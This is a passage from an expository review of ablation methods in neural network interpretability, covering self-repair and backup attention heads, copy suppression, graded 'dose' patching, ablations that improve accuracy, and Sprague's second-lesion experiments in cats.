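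Even a fairly good additive fit can be wrong about single removals. For the H/G network, the best additive formula gives H a value of +2 and G a value of −2, and it explains two thirds of the variation across the four conditions. But it predicts that removing G alone would raise the margin by 2, and the true effect is zero. An additive fit estimates each component's average effect across many networks, of which only one is intact, so the estimate can differ from the effect of removing that component from the intact network.

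*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to interactions among any number of components. It fits decision trees to the results from random subsets and reads the largest interactions off the trees. This works because interactions among many components in language models usually come with interactions among smaller groups of the same components, so the trees can build up from small groups to bigger ones. One test measured accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each measurement took 1.7 seconds, for a total of about two and a half hours.

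Butler and colleagues used the interactions they found to choose which heads to keep. At each number of heads kept, their choice preserved more accuracy than an additive formula's choice did. Interactions within a layer were much stronger in deeper layers. But the method does poorly when an interaction among many components has no interactions among fewer of them to lead to it, as in the odd-or-even function. Butler and colleagues also removed random subsets of about half the heads at a time and scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads to compensate. Some of the interactions they found may therefore not appear when only two or three heads are missing.

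A researcher who has already chosen a set S can avoid most of this computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes each other component twice, once from the intact network and once with S already removed, to find components whose effect is larger without S. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components.

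## Backup components that hide a function

When several components can do the same job, removing one or two may change almost nothing, and the network fails only when all are gone. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a language model handle "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, then tested all 64 subsets of the six. With all six present, the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions was 0.06. Removing any one neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56.

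Keeping only the strongest neuron in the group gave a divergence of 0.68, and adding one particular partner lowered it to 0.07. Yet removing the strongest neuron caused hardly any change, because the others compensated for it. Other groups lack this backup. In a group that copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Removing a single component can also seem harmless because the answer changes only once the effect passes a threshold. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models know. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads push towards the answer from prior knowledge. Removing all 21 flipped some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single removal would have done so. But single removals still lowered the margin of the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7. Self-repair is harder to detect because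 even the margin may barely change.

### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their IOI circuit. Three of its heads, the name movers, attend to the indirect object ("Mary") and copy it to the output. Most types of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to check for others they had missed. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured again which heads directly affected the output, they found new heads supplying the name. They called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the rest attended to both names or mainly to the wrong one.

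One proposed cause of backup components is dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. However, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute to self-repair in GPT-2 small, but self-repair doesn't require it.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation might also damage later processing.

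"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was ablated. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

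### Normalisation and late neurons

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while various models processed ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it didn't restore the whole effect. It varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

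Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, with no attention or MLP block after them to respond. The explanation is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the division leaves everything else slightly larger. For a head with nothing else after it, the result is

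change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change of scale offsets almost two fifths of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication.

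A few neurons in the last MLP layer can also do much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many such neurons opposed the head's signal in the intact model and opposed it less after the head was removed. The neurons doing the repair also varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest.

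Rushing and Nanda also observed that the IOI backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes a head's role on one task rather than a special kind of head. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, such as moving a name, that the earliest one usually does it, and that a later one does it if it still needs doing. This is speculative, and they note that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to show self-repair.

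### Eleven heads in the IOI circuit

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Zhiren Gong and colleagues used zero ablation to remove the IOI circuit's three name movers and eight backups separately, then all eleven heads together. The intact model's margin was 2.57, lower than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, presumably because Gong's team used a single sentence template.

| Removed | Separate losses of margin, added up | Joint loss |
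|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the name movers as one component and the backups as another, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint loss appears only when both groups are removed. A random set of the same size had no such excess.

The margin falls by only 0.28 without the name movers, but the contributions behind it change much more. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads directly adds to the margin:

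| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The contribution of the eight documented backups rises by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16, so the backups provide only about half of the compensation. Wang and colleagues found that two of those 133 heads make the right name less likely, and these two may account for part of the other half.

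### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some common measurements on the intact network can't distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their proof uses a small invented network whose output signal is

signal = q + (1 − q)·b

Here q is 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are gone, and b is the activation of a backup. A third component, with activation n, does not affect the signal. Both b and n are 1 in the intact network, and ablation sets them to 0.

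| Removed | Signal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup b | 1 |
| Irrelevant component n | 1 |
| Primaries | 1 |
| Primaries and b | 0 |
| Primaries and n | 1 |

While q is 1, the term (1 − q)·b is zero for any b. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activation, the same ablation effect (none) and the same gradient (zero), so any score calculated from these three quantities is the same for both. For the same reason, methods that estimate importance from gradients miss every input to an OR gate, as Chen and colleagues show.

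Despite the proof, an intact network can contain clues about which components are backups. Gong and colleagues could identify most of the backups in GPT-2 small without removing anything, by checking how strongly each head attended to the right name, but this requires knowing how name movers behave. Heads whose activity rose and fell with the name movers' were also likely to be backups. Real backups also have some effect in the intact network, where their contribution is 0.57.

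### Measuring each head twice

Given a primary set chosen by the researcher, conditional co-ablation works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate as well and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
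5. Subtract the size of the effect in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It can therefore be computed without the right answer. But it doesn't distinguish changes that help from changes that hurt, so a head that became more harmful without the primary set would also rank highly.

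For IOI, they used the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal with the name movers missing | 0.758 |
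| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Measuring effects only after the name movers are removed works less well because heads that mattered all along still rank highly. Subtracting their original effects corrects for this. Taking this difference matters more than the choice of measure, since the best gradient method scored 0.938 when used the same way. Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20.

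The test is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after removing the same three name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing the name movers. It contained five heads that were built to copy the right name but contributed little in the intact model. Three of the five were also on the original list. Their method scored 0.983 on this second list, while ranking heads by single ablations scored 0.444.

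A control experiment tested whether any equally serious damage would bring out the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it took the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage their removal caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network, and used them as primary sets on new prompts. The backups' average score fell to about 0.40, below chance, so it matters which heads are missing, not just how much damage their loss does.

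Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. With the scaling factors held at their intact values, the backups retained about 80% of their growth. The growth of other heads fell further, and the score rose to 0.983.

### How the backups respond

Gong and colleagues also tried graded ablation, scaling down the name movers' output in steps. At each step, they measured how much more margin the model lost, on average, when they also removed one backup head or one random head.

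| Name movers' output removed | Margin | Extra loss, backup | Extra loss, random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' importance grows almost linearly. If they switched on only when the name movers failed, we would expect little change at first and then a jump, although averaging over eight heads could hide jumps in individual ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that such compensation comes from a connection already active in the intact model, which also fits the steady growth.

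A larger contribution from the backups doesn't prove that they preserve the answer. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore lower the margin by about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

Freezing the top eight heads from their own ranking caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random figure varied widely. But freezing the top eight from the best gradient method caused a loss of 1.36, and none of those heads was a documented backup. A large loss in this test shows that the frozen heads matter once the name movers are gone, but not that they substitute for the name movers.

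They also tested whether, with the name movers removed, removing their top eight heads had the same effect as removing the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 when they used random heads instead. This is only a modest improvement, although the model's full predictions matched considerably better. The method seems good at producing a list of likely backups, but each head on it still needs checking.

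### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. They removed the model's four strongest induction heads, which were the primary set, together with ten more heads chosen by their method. They then compared the damage with that from removing the same four heads plus ten random ones.

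Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random ones in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen. But the method's clear advantage on IOI didn't carry over to this test. Ranking heads by single ablations on the intact model did better in three of the eight models, and the best gradient method did slightly better when averaged over model families, at 6.9 times the random damage against 6.7 for conditional co-ablation.

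That may be because the test counts all damage, including damage from heads that were already important before the primary set was removed. Or induction may have fewer dormant backups, as Rushing and Nanda's observation suggests, though it can still be redundant without them. In six models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared removing five induction heads with removing the larger group they belong to, and describes redundant parts that a search for individual heads misses.

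Another test, also in GPT-2 small, measured repair directly by freezing one head at a time after removing various primary sets. The amount of repair correlated with the method's ranking in the expected direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

The method also requires the researcher to supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since supplying only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the full set did more harm, lowering the score to 0.74. Single ablations may not identify a good primary set, because self-repair makes the primary components look unimportant too. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring direct effects on the output.

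### Interpreting a small effect

A researcher who removed only the name movers would see 11% of the margin disappear and might conclude that they hardly matter, even though they directly contribute 2.52 to a margin of 2.57. Removing only the backups would make them look similarly unimportant. A null result from a small ablation therefore doesn't show that a component is unused.

A large direct effect but a small ablation effect suggests self-repair. This comparison works best for late components that write straight to the output. Early components mostly act through later ones, so their direct effects are small even when the components matter. A researcher studying early components has to remove likely substitutes as well, or freeze later components so that they can't compensate.

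Self-repair is usually incomplete, so important components often still stand out in single ablations. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for circuit searches, which only need to identify the components that belong in the circuit, not measure their exact effects. Self-repair is more likely to mislead when a component is borderline or when the goal is to remove a behaviour. Deleting the three name movers from GPT-2 small would leave most of its preference for the right name, and even deleting all eleven heads would leave about half.

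## Components that work against each other

Some components reduce the logit of the right answer even in an intact network. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has two such attention heads, called negative name movers by Wang and colleagues. When "Mary" is the right continuation, these heads lower its logit. They lower it less when the name movers are ablated, which contributes to self-repair.

### Copy suppression

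McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the stronger of the two heads, head 7 of layer 10 (10.7), does on ordinary text. In the saying "All's fair in love and war", the earlier layers predict "love" again after "and", because a word that has just appeared is more likely than usual to recur. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more probable.

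The head attends to earlier tokens in the text that the residual stream already favours as the next token. McDougall and colleagues checked this from the head's weights by giving it an artificial input that predicted a single token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to that same token. Its output does roughly the reverse of copying, lowering the logit of the token it attends to. For 84.7% of tokens, that logit was among the ten that fell furthest.

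They then ran what amounts to a preserve-only test inside a single head, removing everything the head does except attending to strongly predicted tokens and lowering their logits. The remaining behavior reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

On IOI, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it occurs earlier in the sentence. Copying is correct on this task, so a head that usually improves predictions makes them worse here. With the name movers removed, the residual stream favours "Mary" less strongly when it reaches head 10.7. The head then attends less to the name and lowers its logit by less, without any need for a mechanism that detects damage.

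McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin changed after they removed the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less.

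When the researchers stopped the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the right name from influencing later heads, most backups contributed about as much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must control these backups, but the study did not identify it.

### Why opposing heads form

Training rewards a language model for its average performance over a huge range of text, so a head can survive even if it does harm on one task. McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative explanations for what negative heads gain the model:

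- They may curb overconfidence. Raising a probability that is already close to 1 gains little if the prediction is right and costs a lot if it is wrong. Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, whereas most heads increase it.
- Early heads may learn to copy words crudely, and later heads may then learn to correct them.
- GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which favours repeating the current token. Negative heads may cancel this tendency. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

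McDougall and colleagues suggested testing the second explanation on models saved partway through training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined such snapshots of several Pythia models on IOI in *Copying Before Suppression*. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The same dip occurred in all nine additional training runs they checked. Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text kept falling.

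Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of attention heads that seemed to cause the wrong preference, then tested the set on new names and sentences. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages raised the margin by 0.80. To check that these heads copy names, they changed the name the heads received from its first mention, and the heads' support moved to the new name.

In the fully trained model, one head lowers the repeated name's logit the most. At the low point, that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Copying the head's final weights into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, depending on model size. Crude copying therefore came before suppression, as the second explanation predicts. The match with GPT-2 small is incomplete, because the Pythia head helps on IOI by lowering the wrong name, whereas head 10.7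 lowers the right one.

The same intervention can help early in training and hurt later. Dahiya and Blondin used random numbers to overwrite the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the margin by 0.92 at the low point but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training.

### Ablation as a dose

The copy suppression account implies that a negative head should gradually suppress less as the signal it opposes gets weaker. A single ablation cannot show this because it compares only two conditions, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps.

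In the paper's main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, so one is true and the other false. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the paper identifies one or two MLP neurons, the "core", that carry much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they take on the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

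For one core neuron, let v be the value that a researcher inserts, m the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the current statement and 2 on its partner. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4.

| Inserted value | v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own value | 6 | +1 |
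| An average over many statements | 5 | +½ |
| The midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| The partner's value | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two statements, and −1 reverses it. Zero ablation here pushes the neuron past its value on the partner statement. On the partner, zero ablation is a dose of +2, so it favours neither verdict over the pair as a whole, though it pushes strongly one way or the other on each statement.

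The dose also depends on how far apart the two values are. If they were 4.5 and 3.5, zero would be a dose of −8 on the first statement. In the real models, the dose from mean ablation averaged near 0 but was as large as 5.1 on individual pairs. Researchers who ablate with a constant therefore give each input a different dose without choosing it. To set the dose, Ahmad and colleagues had to let the inserted value depend on the pair, so their experiment is strictly a graded form of patching rather than an ablation.

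### Counterweights and relays

With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of other directions, mostly single neurons, in later layers. They replaced a direction's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core is held at the mirror-image value, and recorded how much margin was lost. This loss is the direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their proposed law is a straight line:

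E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which contributes less as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict less, or supports it more, as the core's signal weakens.

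A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B promotes the word "wrong", and its contribution changes sign. The fitted slope is −0.727, and the value labeled "own" is −0.332 for true statements and −0.103 for false ones.

| Condition | True, measured | True, line | False, measured | False, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (λ = +1) | −1.42 | −1.06 | −0.72 | −0.83 |
| Core reversed (λ = −1) | +0.47 | +0.40 | +0.61 | +0.62 |

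The neuron pushes against the right verdict in the intact model and towards it once the core is reversed. Normalisation cannot explain this, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number and so cannot change a sign. The law is only approximate, since the line misses one of the four measurements in the table by 0.36. This neuron has the most clearly detectable curve of the directions tested.

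Across the four models, 68 of the 81 directions that the core could influence had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This criterion did not test whether the responses were linear. To check this, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

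These test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict the responses fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted these responses better than the law did. Beyond −1, most responses level off and no longer follow the line. The law therefore describes a roughly proportional response within the range of values the core naturally takes.

The proportion of counterweights may not be typical either. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions by their labels, keeping those whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens included words for truth or falsehood. A direction without a readable label could behave differently. They also count every direction with a negative slope as a counterweight, including some that never oppose the answer. One such direction in Mistral behaves like a backup, supporting the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.39 with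 the core reversed, according to its fitted line.

This matters for their results on IOI, where other researchers had already chosen and labelled the heads. The core was two of the three name movers. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which performs copy suppression, had the steepest slope, at −0.886. The other six were the third name mover and five documented backups, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. Copy suppression and backup copying therefore look alike on this measure, although copy suppression lowers the correct name's logit and backup copying raises it.

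Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third, the weaker negative name mover, had a curved response because it receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the core, the response became nearly straight and its slope almost four times as steep. McDougall and colleagues had found the same connection. When one negative head has already suppressed a token, the other has less to suppress.

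### Standing or recruited compensation

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is a standing coefficient, meaning the slope exists in the intact model and an ablation only reveals it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant components that become active when the primary set is removed. The two accounts overlap more than their wording suggests.

The small network used in the proof about dormant backups shows the overlap. Its signal is q + (1 − q)·b, so when b is 1 the backup contributes 1 − q, which is zero while the primary components are intact and q is 1. If q can take values between 0 and 1, this contribution grows linearly as soon as q falls. Treating q as the dose makes "own" 1 and γ −1, so the backup meets the definition of a standing counterweight as well as that of a dormant component.

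The accounts conflict on whether any component stays inactive when the primary signal weakens slightly and switches on only when that signal is nearly gone. Ahmad and colleagues accept that finding such a component would refute their explanation wherever it occurred. On IOI, the evidence so far favours their explanation, because the backups already contribute in the intact model and their importance grew steadily under graded ablation.

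Both groups measured averages over many prompts, though, and an average can rise gradually even if the backup switches on abruptly on each prompt. Suppose that on four prompts the backup switches fully on when the primary signal has lost 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its strength, respectively. After losses of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backup's average contribution would be ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 of its maximum, which is a straight line.

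To decide between the accounts, researchers would have to weaken the primary components in small steps and follow each backup on individual prompts. A backup with a standing coefficient should respond from the first step, while one that acts as a switch should respond only past some threshold. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 would be good places to start, because both are documented backups but neither had a slope reliably different from zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the contribution of head 10.6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are missing. The two studies used different interventions and measures, so this is not yet a counterexample. Ahmad and colleagues also found reliable slopes for all ten heads when they set the reference values in a different way.

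### Removals that help

If some components push a network away from the right answer, removing them should improve performance, and researchers have reported this in many kinds of network. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train small networks to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole. Each network had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and the researchers zeroed blocks of neighbouring units. Most removals of 30% of a layer did harm or made little difference, but some raised the reward, particularly in the second layer of the pendulum network. The researchers suggest that some units play competing roles, which is plausible, but removing blocks this large does not show which units compete or how.

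Later, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* zeroed single attention heads in a language model and found that removing some of them made the model better at mathematics. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) did the same with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Removing one harmful head raised mean recall, a measure of how often the model retrieves the right match, by up to 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further.

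Removing more heads can undo the benefit of removing a few. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a few heads in a 15-billion-parameter model gave up to 271 more correct predictions on a code-completion task. In smaller models, zeroing between 100 and 400 of the selected heads made every correct prediction wrong.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for helpful removals more systematically, in three language models with about 3 billion parameters and 576 to 672 heads each. Their search works as follows:

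1. Zero each head alone and measure accuracy on a discovery set, usually of 2,000 examples.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal gives the best results.
3. Test every combination of up to three of these ten, which makes 175 sets.
4. Choose the best set and measure its effect once on new examples.

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
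| Yes/no questions | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Choosing a sentence ending | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| Writing code | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. SmolLM3's gain of 13.1 points on arithmetic was unusually large, and nine of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points. Some of these could be luck, since a gain of 1.6 points on the coding test is only eight problems out of 500. But if the removals made no difference and each result were a coin toss, the probability of twelve gains would be 1 in 4,096. The final examples were not used in the search, so selection bias cannot explain the pattern.

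The search can miss good sets, because a head whose removal helps only when another head is also removed may not reach the top ten. It also doesn't explain why the chosen heads do harm. Some may be useful for other tasks, as head 10.7 is. Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically how training can produce such heads.

### A compromise between two tasks

Their model learns two tasks from three features, U, V and W, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. On task A, the model receives U and V, and the right answer is bV, so the model should ignore U. On task B, it receives U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW. The constants a, b and c are positive. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but it must use the same weight for U on both tasks.

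Call that weight w. Training can fit V and W perfectly, so the remaining average squared errors come from U alone:

- error on A = w²
- error on B = (w − a)²

The sum is smallest when w = a/2, halfway between the best value for task A (0) and the best value for task B (a). If one attention head carries only U, removing that head sets w to 0.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
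| Intact, w = a/2 | a²/4 | a²/4 | a²/2 |
| Head removed, w = 0 | 0 | a² | a² |

With a = 2, the removal lowers the error on A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on B from 1 to 4, which doubles the total error. The intact model is the best possible for the two tasks together, so training has not failed.

Any division of U's weight among the model's three heads gives the same predictions, so the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that one head will carry U. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from very small random weights concentrates each feature almost entirely in one head. A head's coefficient for a feature is roughly a product of four trainable numbers, so each number grows faster when the others are larger. A head that starts slightly ahead therefore grows faster and fits the feature before the other heads' coefficients have grown much.

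Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the others. V and W each have a 2/3 probability of being in a different head from U, so U is alone in its head with probability 4/9. Removing the head with U also helps task A if the head carries W as well, since A doesn't use W, but this hurts task B more than removing U alone would. If the head carries U and V, removing it also destroys the signal that A needs. The error on A then becomes b², which is an improvement only if b is less than a/2.

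Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains the gains in their language models. The conflict arises because the simplified model cannot adjust its use of U to the task, even though its input shows which task it has, since V is missing on B and W on A. A real language model can change what its heads do according to the prompt, so it may avoid many such compromises. A direct test of the mechanism would be to remove the three heads that impair SmolLM3's arithmetic and look for tasks that get worse.

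## Second lesions that restore function in brains

Brain researchers knew that removing tissue could improve function long before anyone ablated an attention head. In the best-known case, a second lesion restored an ability that a first lesion had destroyed.

### Sprague's cats

James Sprague described this case in 1966. It involves the visual cortex and the superior colliculi, a pair of bumps in the midbrain that select a target and turn the eyes, head and body towards it. Each side of the brain mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field. If the first lesion is on the right, the experiment goes like this:

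1. Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex on the right.
2. The cat stopped turning towards things on its left. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function*, a review of this work, describes the loss as severe and permanent.
3. Sprague then removed the left superior colliculus, or cut the commissure, the bridge of fibres between the two colliculi.
4. The cat turned towards things on its left again.

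The right visual cortex was still missing after the second operation, so some other structure must have been able to guide the cat's turns, and something must have been suppressing it until then. The most likely structure was the right colliculus. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* notes that removing visual cortex also impairs undamaged circuits on the same side, chiefly the colliculus. Sprague proposed that the left colliculus was suppressing the right one, which had lost its usual input from the cortex. Removing the left colliculus, or cutting the fibres between the two, would end the suppression.

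The cats' sight improved only partially, according to Smania, Fonte and colleagues (2013) in *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*. *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments* describes the improvement as an ability to orient to things and locate them. A cat that turns towards an object knows roughly where it is, but may not be able to tell what it is.

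### Which fibres carry the suppression

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that the left colliculus itself suppresses the right one. Rafal (2024), in *Seeing without a Scene*, describes injections of ibotenic acid into the colliculus opposite the cortical lesion. The acid disables nerve cells but spares fibres passing through the colliculus, and the injections did not restore orienting.

Rafal traces the suppression to the substantia nigra, another part of the midbrain. Some of its fibres run through the colliculus on their own side, cross the midline and inhibit the colliculus on the other side. Both of Sprague's operations would have cut these fibres. On this account, removing the left colliculus helped mainly by cutting the fibres passing through it, rather than by removing the colliculus's own cells.

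Other results fit this account. Destroying a particular zone of the left substantia nigra also restores orienting, as does releasing the right colliculus from inhibition (Ciaramitaro, Todd and Rosenquist, 1997, *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli*). The right substantia nigra also inhibits the right colliculus, so destroying it should have helped too, but Grantome, a database of research grants, lists another 1997 paper by Ciaramitaro's group reporting that it did not. Either the source of the inhibition matters, or losing inhibition is only part of the explanation.

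Researchers can also silence a region temporarily by cooling it. In cats, cooling part of the parietal cortex on one side makes the animal neglect the opposite half of space, and cooling the matching area on the other side too reverses the neglect. Full ablation of the pair therefore restores the behaviour that partial ablation destroys. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* extended the test to two cats that had permanently lost the visual cortex of one hemisphere. Cooling the parietal area or the colliculus on the intact side restored orienting to the blind side.

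The result of cooling the colliculus is hard to reconcile with that of the ibotenic acid injections, since both methods silence the cells there. Perhaps cooling also blocked fibres passing through. Rafal reports both findings without resolving the conflict.

A second lesion can also make the loss complete. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes monkeys that could not detect spots of light in part of the visual field after losing primary visual cortex, but recovered over a month or two. Damage to the colliculus alone did not impair detection. After both lesions, the monkeys were completely blind wherever the affected parts of the visual field overlapped. The second lesion had destroyed the colliculus on the same side as the missing cortex, the route that had made recovery possible. Sprague had removed the colliculus on the other side, leaving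 that route intact.

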